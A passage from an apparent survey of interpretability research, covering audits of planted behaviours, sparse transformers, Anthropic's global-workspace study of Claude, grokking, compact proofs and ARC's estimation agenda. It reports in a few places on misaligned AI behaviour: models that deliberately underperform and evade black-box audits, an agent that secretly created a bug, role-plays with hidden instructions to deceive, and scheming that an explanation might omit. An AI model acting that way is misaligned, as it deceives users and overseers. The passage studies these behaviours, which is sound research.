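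*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that audits without internal tools succeeded more often on models that more readily put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). A high success rate may therefore show mainly that a model readily reveals its bias when questioned. The gains from internal methods in these benchmarks are modest, but so far the tests have covered only a few ways of presenting activations to an AI agent. In a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

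### Networks trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to analyze. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Nobody chose the circuits in advance, so explanations of them can't be compared with a known answer, but the circuits are small enough for a person to check each part.

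Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss on each of 20 simple tasks, with everything else mean-ablated. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double and negative for single. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

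A circuit for closing lists allowed a riskier test. The circuit measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model failed to close nested lists properly when they were very long. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that they share this weakness, and perhaps the mechanism.

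*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and could explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones in sparse models, but not in dense models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, affecting whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

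### Whether results carry over to natural mechanisms

A method can succeed on planted mechanisms because planting makes them unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours or knowledge. Comparing their activations with those of the original models revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many aims and should leave much weaker traces. The study recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

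Gupta et al. and Zhong et al. reply that failure is still informative, since a method that struggles on a simple planted mechanism is unlikely to work on a harder natural one. This is a good argument in most cases, but planting can also make a mechanism harder for a particular method to find, as with the tiny gradients in InterpBench.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools for inspecting a model's internals on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI agent renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked another AI agent to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving this agent SAE features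 or either of two tools that describe activations in words did not improve its predictions, though all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours. The result was the same with predictors from three companies.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool's outputs stated this explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This is the strongest evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the task changed along with the behaviours. An auditor has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas this agent already knew the behaviour and had to predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from using steering and patching, because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment it was supposed to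 predict. To tell whether the task or the type of behaviour explains the results, researchers would have to give the same tools the same task on both planted and natural behaviours.

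## Predicting behaviour not yet observed

Researchers can test an explanation of a network by using it to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after a change to its training. A correct prediction is usually stronger evidence than a good fit to old results, because anyone who knows the results can keep adjusting an explanation until it fits. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar when they asked an AI agent to predict the effects of edits it had not seen.

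New data help us choose between rival explanations only if the explanations make different predictions about them. Suppose two explanations are equally plausible and fit every past result equally well. If one gives a new result a probability of 90% and the other 10%, observing that result makes the first nine times as likely as the second. If both give it 90%, observing it leaves them equally likely. In the example of the male doctors, Lee and colleagues note that such a difference in predictions also shows which intervention would fix the model.

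### Predicting how models treat new inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) deliberately created such a disagreement. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, every closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(".

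The researchers used the behaviour of each model's attention heads on familiar strings to predict which rule the model would apply to unfamiliar ones. Models with heads that tracked the nesting usually did apply the nesting rule. In one version of the experiment, however, ablating the heads did not change the models' behaviour on new strings. The heads were a sign of which rule a model would apply but did not carry it out, perhaps because the same training conditions favoured both the heads and the rule. A correct prediction therefore does not confirm that the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour, though it can still be useful for forecasting.

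Causal evidence can still make forecasts more reliable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions. Their two methods start from a variable with a known causal role, such as the city in a question about a landmark. Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed the variable on a given input. Value probing reads the variable's value and predicts correctness from it. Both methods worked well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods that chose features without considering their causal role. Researchers must find the right variable before they can use either method.

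### A competition in predicting robustness

A model can solve a problem by a method that fails when the numbers change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect such cases, scheduled for announcement in July 2026. Entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve it after the change.

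The organisers rewrite each problem as a template with a program that computes the answer. They can then generate as many variants as they like, for example by changing the lengths of a triangle's sides in a geometry problem. They label a model non-robust on a problem if it fails on most of the variants, and they leave out unclear cases. Of the 180 problems, 30 form a hidden test set. Testing at least eight models on these 30 gives about 240 test cases, although cases that share a problem are not independent.

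The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time (±7.5 points), which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A classifier that used signals of the model's confidence while it reasoned scored 69.2% (±10.1 points). A good score in this competition therefore doesn't require explaining how a model solves problems. An entry based on a proposed mechanism would need to outscore the confidence classifier to show that the mechanism improves prediction.

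### Creating or preventing a mechanism

An explanation can also predict what will happen if researchers change how a model is trained. The best-known example concerns induction heads. When a token appears again, these heads attend to whatever followed it the first time and copy that. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", for instance, they raise the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

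*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, a model's ability to predict later text better by using earlier text. The paper measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In transformers with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models showed no such abrupt improvement. They normally can't form induction heads, because doing so requires a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before.

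Two things that happen at the same time may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key at the position before:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This gives a one-layer model the information it needs to form induction heads. One-layer models then went through the phase change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The hypothesis had predicted both results. The new keys might have helped in-context learning in some other way, however, and the evidence from large models was mostly correlational.

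Researchers have also tried to prevent induction heads from forming. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), Sahin, Feucht and colleagues computed the training loss without the tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The models had fewer and weaker induction heads than normally trained models, but did about as well on tasks whose answers did not appear in the prompt. This suggests that copying is not a necessary step towards some kinds of in-context learning.

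In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues penalised a BERT model during training for attending between grammatically related words. Suppressing this pattern throughout training harmed the model's grammatical ability, but suppressing it for a short time improved the final model, apparently because the pattern had been competing with other useful ones.

### Five predictions from a theory of the brain

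A theory from another field can supply predictions about many tasks at once. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain takes place in specialised systems that work separately. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tests whether something in Anthropic's Claude models functions in the same way. The researchers studied how information is used inside the models and took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

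They began by looking for representations that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same token or any later one:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers token positions t, later or equal positions t′, and 1,000 passages of text. On a single prompt, an activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging keeps the general tendency. Applying the lens to an activation gives a score for every token:

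lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling step before the output. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction associated with one token. The J-space consists of the activations that researchers can build by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Sums of this kind never explained more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations beyond what random directions explained.

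To test whether a concept matters, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. They put the directions for "spider" and "ant" in a matrix V and find how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then exchange the two amounts:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

If c is (3, 0.5), σ(c) is (0.5, 3), and the rest of the activation stays the same. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before this swap and 6 after it.

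The theory suggested five properties. These are the tests and results, mainly for Sonnet 4.5:

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report the contents | Swap "soccer" for "rugby" before the model names the sport it has thought of | The new item reached the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| The model can control the contents | Tell the model to think of citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" topped the readout at several layers |
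| Reasoning uses the contents | Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of trials |
| Many tasks can use the same contents | Make the same swap, such as France for China, in questions about capitals, languages and continents | 76 of 192 answers changed as predicted, or 101 with a stronger swap |
| Routine tasks don't need the contents | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | The model named the language as French but continued the passage in Spanish |

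Some of these results are more informative than others. Gurnee and colleagues expected the first because they built the lens from effects on the model's output. The evidence for control is weaker than it looks, because merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to think about it. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence, but not to zero.

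The reasoning test was riskier. One rival explanation is that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer, 8. If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answers, but it took effect about 17% earlier. Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the unspoken steps without using the lens, and split each into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part explained 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it as predicted in 28%, and in 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role, because the larger part could easily have had the larger effect.

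Swaps often failed for number words, which were only weakly present in the readout. These failures are harder to interpret because Claude may process small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The broader account is consistent with either explanation, so this test could not have refuted it.

*Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, summarises Erik Hoel's objection that the account is trivial because it drops most of the requirements for a global workspace, except those that naturally accompany reportability. This criticism is fair for the first test but less persuasive for the reasoning tests, because a model may be able to report a concept without using it to work out an answer.

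The lens also has limits that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge:

- It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.
- It lists concepts without showing how they relate to one another.
- Some readouts make no sense, and readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise. The lens may be failing there, or those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words.
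- It does not show what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

A version developed for longer words changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German" by replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven.

### What survives without the J-space

If the J-space works as a workspace, suppressing it should damage flexible reasoning more than routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They spared the directions for the words the model was most likely to output next, to avoid simply deleting its answer.

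With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet still classified sentiment, judged grammar, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice knowledge questions about as well as before. It did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at translating, drawing analogies, summarising, writing sonnets and answering open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working. The account explains this well, since written steps reduce the need to hold intermediate results internally.

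It is much harder to tell in advance which tasks are flexible and which are routine. It isn't obvious why finding the odd one out should survive the ablation while completing an analogy does not. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. They also suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't, but then the claim that automatic tasks survive would be true by definition. Classifying a set of new tasks before running the ablation would be a stronger test.

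### Training a model on reflections it never writes

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something different when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted.

Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 tasks from Claude's training environments, let Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off partway. They then added a question, such as whether there were principles it should be considering. Haiku wrote a reflection in response, with the help of excerpts from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the excerpts and trained Haiku to produce these reflections. They computed the loss only on the reflections, so the training never directly rewarded better behaviour on the tasks.

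The researchers tested Haiku without asking it to reflect. In 27 cases, Haiku had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. In 100 role-plays, Haiku received hidden instructions to deceive the user. A language model graded each response from 0 (fully honest) to 1 (outright deceptive). Finally, the researchers removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection whose presence had increased most after training.

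| | Invented bugs | With the directions removed | Role-plays | With the directions removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training made Haiku more honest on both tests, as predicted. On the invented bugs, removing the directions closed almost the entire gap between the trained and original models and had no effect on the original. On the role-plays, removing them made both models more deceptive and shrank the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement on this test must have come through something else.

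Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he calls the training experiment very cool but weak evidence for the account, because several other theories of how language models work could have motivated it. For example, training on any text about honesty might make a model more honest. The ablation on the invented bugs partly answers this objection, since it links the improvement to particular directions. Training another copy on the same reflections, placed after unrelated tasks, would help further. If the workspace account is right, that copy should improve less, because the reflections would not be tied to the situations in which Haiku has to act.

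### Tests proposed by neuroscientists

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, commented on drafts of the study. They suggested further tests in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and some of their proposals led to new experiments. Because the tests were proposed before the results were known, the results are more convincing than patterns noticed afterwards.

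Gurnee and colleagues looked for evidence of ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. They mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This matches the prediction, but the full activations also behaved this way, and the J-space became all-or-nothing only somewhat sooner. Earlier work had also found sharp boundaries in middle layers without assuming a workspace. The result is therefore better evidence of a change at that depth than of a special role for the J-space.

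In another test, a passage hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and Claude had to name either the implied country or a different one, depending on the instruction. Removing the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the direction in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Claude therefore seems to need the early representation to avoid the word, but not to say it.

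Dehaene and Naccache also proposed adapting trace conditioning, in which people or animals learn to link two events separated by a delay. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin", for example, always ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. They also suggested testing whether the J-space represents confidence and the limits of the model's knowledge, and whether the model follows the overall pattern of a sequence when the most recent items point to a different continuation.

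A possible sign of self-monitoring is more ambiguous. When told not to think about something, Claude usually failed, and "damn" then appeared in the J-space on 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the model before its training as an assistant. The word might be a reaction to the failure or to the prohibition itself, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown which. Comparing failures with successes would help, but successes were rare with these prompts.

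### Results on open models

Anyone can repeat the simpler experiments on a model with public weights. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, tried a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" topped the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24, but "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. The test repeated the readout but not the swap, so it doesn't show that Gemma uses the concept.

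Nanda and two colleagues tried a wider set of experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over only 25 passages. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words. Swaps had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructing it to think about a concept worked moderately well. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is less capable than Claude.

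The most important difference is their result for two-step questions, where swapping the intermediate concept worked but swapping the answer always worked better. Qwen might therefore represent France and Paris so similarly that changing one also changes the other, with no separate intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. He still considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence from Claude persuasive, partly because the intermediate results in arithmetic appeared in the order the calculation required.

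The lens also led Nanda's team to a new hypothesis. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readouts after ambiguous sentences. When the team steered against the directions for these tokens, Qwen was less likely to recognise puns, wordplay and rhymes. The team calls this result preliminary, because steering may simply have damaged the model.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied another Qwen model alongside the looped models Ouro and Huginn, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Removing the direction for the main concept in the prompt left 72% of previously correct answers intact in Qwen, 71% in Ouro and 61% in Huginn. Removing the direction for an unrelated word changed none, so the concept's direction does matter. In looped models, answers survive partly because the next pass can restore a single deleted direction,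 so removing only one underestimates how much the J-space contributes.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure to replicate on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied large commercial models and don't know whether small ones have a workspace. Until the account predicts how large a model must be to develop a workspace, a failure on GPT-2 is at most weak evidence against it.

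## Mathematical theory and proof

The workspace account is stated in words, so some of its predictions are vague. When researchers can write an explanation as equations, they can derive its predictions for the weights, activations and outputs, and compare each with the network.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known example is a small transformer that does addition modulo 113. Given a and b, each from 0 to 112, it has to output a + b, minus 113 if the total is 113 or more. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

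The proposed algorithm turns each number into an angle. For a frequency w_k = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, the network represents a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Its attention and MLP layers then add the two angles, A = w_k a and B = w_k b:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For every possible answer c, with angle C = w_k c, the output matrices compute

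cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, but it can be almost as high for a wrong answer, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. With k = 1, the correct answer 2 scores 1 and the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87. With k = 5, they score 1 and −0.87. Adding the scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

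If this is right, the weights should contain only a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found six in the matrix that turns numbers into vectors, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The map from neurons to logits should then need ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The part of the map outside those ten directions was less than 0.55% of the map's size.

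The activations also followed the first identity. Along the cosine direction for k = 14, they were close to

44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b)

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and there would be no reason to expect them in a network that solved the task differently.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation:

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
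|---|---:|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas that each use one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Random guessing would give a loss of about 4.73, so the network does worse than chance without the ten directions. Two of the simplified versions slightly outperformed the original network, which suggests that the parts the explanation leaves out contribute nothing useful.

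### Watching the algorithm form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in copies of the network saved during training. Restricted loss is a copy's loss when only those frequencies are kept in its logits. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorization.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, it built the general algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this phase, although ordinary training and test loss barely changed. In the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, the network shed what it had memorised and test loss dropped suddenly. Weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights, seems to drive the change, because the general algorithm needs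 smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or a similar rule, these networks did not grok.

Researchers can calculate these measures only after they have worked out the final algorithm, and the measures do not predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 theory by Varma and colleagues that made new predictions. It treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. A network that has grokked should therefore return to memorising if researchers continue training it on a small enough set of examples, an effect called ungrokking. If the number of examples is near the tipping point between the two circuits, a network should reach only partial accuracy on new pairs, which is called semi-grokking.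 Experiments confirmed both effects.

### Similar networks, different algorithms

A thorough explanation of one network may not apply to similar networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks much like Nanda and colleagues' often solve the same task with a different algorithm, which it calls the Pizza. It calls the original algorithm the Clock. The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies on the line at angle w_k(a + b)/2, so it carries information about the sum, but its distance from the centre is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, the average falls near the centre and carries little information about the sum. Networks often run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Which of the two algorithms a network uses changes sharply as researchers vary its width or the strength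 of its attention.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one number. In one Pizza network that added on a clock with 59 hours, a neuron with a frequency of 15 responded strongly to numbers about 3.9 (59/15) apart. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is. The abstract description may apply to more networks, but editing a particular network's weights still requires knowing which version it uses.

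### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Nanda and colleagues could test every pair of numbers, but larger models have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of how their models work to avoid some of that checking. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

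The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so 41 gets about 3.5 times (e^1.24) as much weight as 40. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

A compact proof combines a program that calculates a number b from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that b can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs, and its tightness by how close b is to the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 would give a short, valid proof, but the bound would be useless. Running the model on every input sequence gives the exact accuracy, but it takes the most computation and requires no understanding of how the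 model works.

In the "cubic" proof by Gross and colleagues, the program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For (3, 17, 40, 12), it keeps 40 as the largest number and 12 at the end, and fills the other places with 40 and at most one of the remaining numbers. Because attention takes a weighted average, a model that is right on all these simpler sequences is provably right on the original too. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

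Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The last column below is an estimate of how many numbers it would still take to describe the model's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions.

| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Accuracy proved | Unexplained numbers (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
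| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without tracking shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| With simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The fourth row shows how easily a proof can lose accuracy. Suppose two parts of a model contribute 10 and 0 on one kind of input, and 0 and 10 on another. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only that the total is at least 0. Gross and colleagues avoided some of this loss by moving the variation that two parts share into one of them before taking the worst cases.

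Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. Among proofs that treated attention as depending only on the size of the number, the bound was tighter for models where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found it. But the proved accuracy of about 70% is far below the true 99.92%, even though these models are tiny and the explanation is good.

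The main obstacle is that small errors add up in the worst case, and a proof has to assume the worst possible value for everything it does not explain. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that does as much damage as possible. When they approximated each of the matrices behind attention separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in real networks. A larger model would have more layers for errors to pass through, as well as MLPs, which this study left out.

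### Replacing proof with estimation

Average errors are much smaller than worst-case errors. If each of 100 parts is off by 1 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work on compact proofs, is therefore trying to estimate what a network does without proving it. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of verbal ones.

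ARC most wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. If M(x) is the model's output on input x, and C(M(x)) is 1 when that output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, this frequency is the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs the model will receive. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that testing random inputs is extremely slow if catastrophes are rare. ARC hopes to estimate the average from the network's structure instead, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

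This plan relies on ARC's matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, presents the principle as a conjecture that a method that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can. The best evidence comes from wide MLPs with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N random tests, its method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. If N is a million, that is a probability of one in 100 million, and random testing would miss such an event about 99% of the time. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, but the result was no better than ordinary training.

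Random networks are an easier case than trained networks, which have structure that the method must first find. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation could omit scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing other aims. The omission might go unnoticed because scheming may contribute nothing to the performance that researchers set out to explain. An ARC researcher replied that the group had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025, though critics might not find them more comforting.

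### Learning mechanics

A more general theory would explain why training produces the mechanisms that researchers find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and 13 others, argues that such a theory is emerging and proposes to call it learning mechanics. The paper gives five lines of evidence:

- Researchers can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly.
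- Very wide or deep networks often become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity.
- Some overall quantities, such as loss, follow simple laws.
- Theory can separate the effects of training settings. For example, engineers can now choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one.
- Different architectures trained on different data often behave alike and learn similar representations, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

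Deep linear networks are the standard solvable case. They have several layers but no nonlinear functions, so they can learn only linear relationships. Take the smallest example, with two weights and output w₂w₁x, which has to learn to multiply x by s. Let u = w₂w₁ and suppose the loss is ½(s − u)². If the weights start equal and training takes very small steps, then

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

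where u₀ is the starting value of u. This curve is almost flat at first, rises quickly and then levels off at s. If u₀ = 0.001, a strong relationship with s = 4 is half learned at t ≈ 1.0, while a weak one with s = 1 is half learned at t ≈ 3.5.

In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable data and starting weights, the training of a larger linear network can be described by separate equations of this kind. The network learns stronger relationships in the data before weaker ones. An ability that seems to appear suddenly can therefore come from a smooth process, as it did in the modular addition network. Nonlinear networks also tend to learn simpler functions first, but the exact solution does not apply to them.

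Another result concerns the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. In real networks, when each step uses all the training data, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theory explains why it stops rising and closely predicts the path of the weights, but nobody has yet explained in general why it rises.

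Such results mostly describe averages and totals. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule, and researchers in learning mechanics likewise aim to predict a network's loss without identifying which attention head carries "Paris" to the end of the Eiffel prompt. The paper compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. It suggests that theorists could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often take for granted, such as the idea that features correspond to directions. Accurate averages would be less useful for ARC's problem, where the behaviour that matters may be extremely rare.

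### Scaling laws and their conditions

Scaling laws are the most widely used laws of this kind. They describe how a model's loss falls as it gets more computing power, data or weights. A simple version for compute, C, is

L(C) = (C₀/C)^α

where researchers estimate C₀ and α from smaller models. They can then predict the loss of a larger model before training it. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and another tenfold increase would lower the new, smaller loss by 11%. The law holds only within a family of similar architectures, and a fair test must also keep the data and training method the same. No existing theory can reliably work out α from the data and architecture of a realistic model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can also forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage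 in which it learns to predict text.

Recent data from OpenAI seem to depart from standard scaling laws, which would suggest that the fall in pretraining loss slows down. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results for 13 models on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

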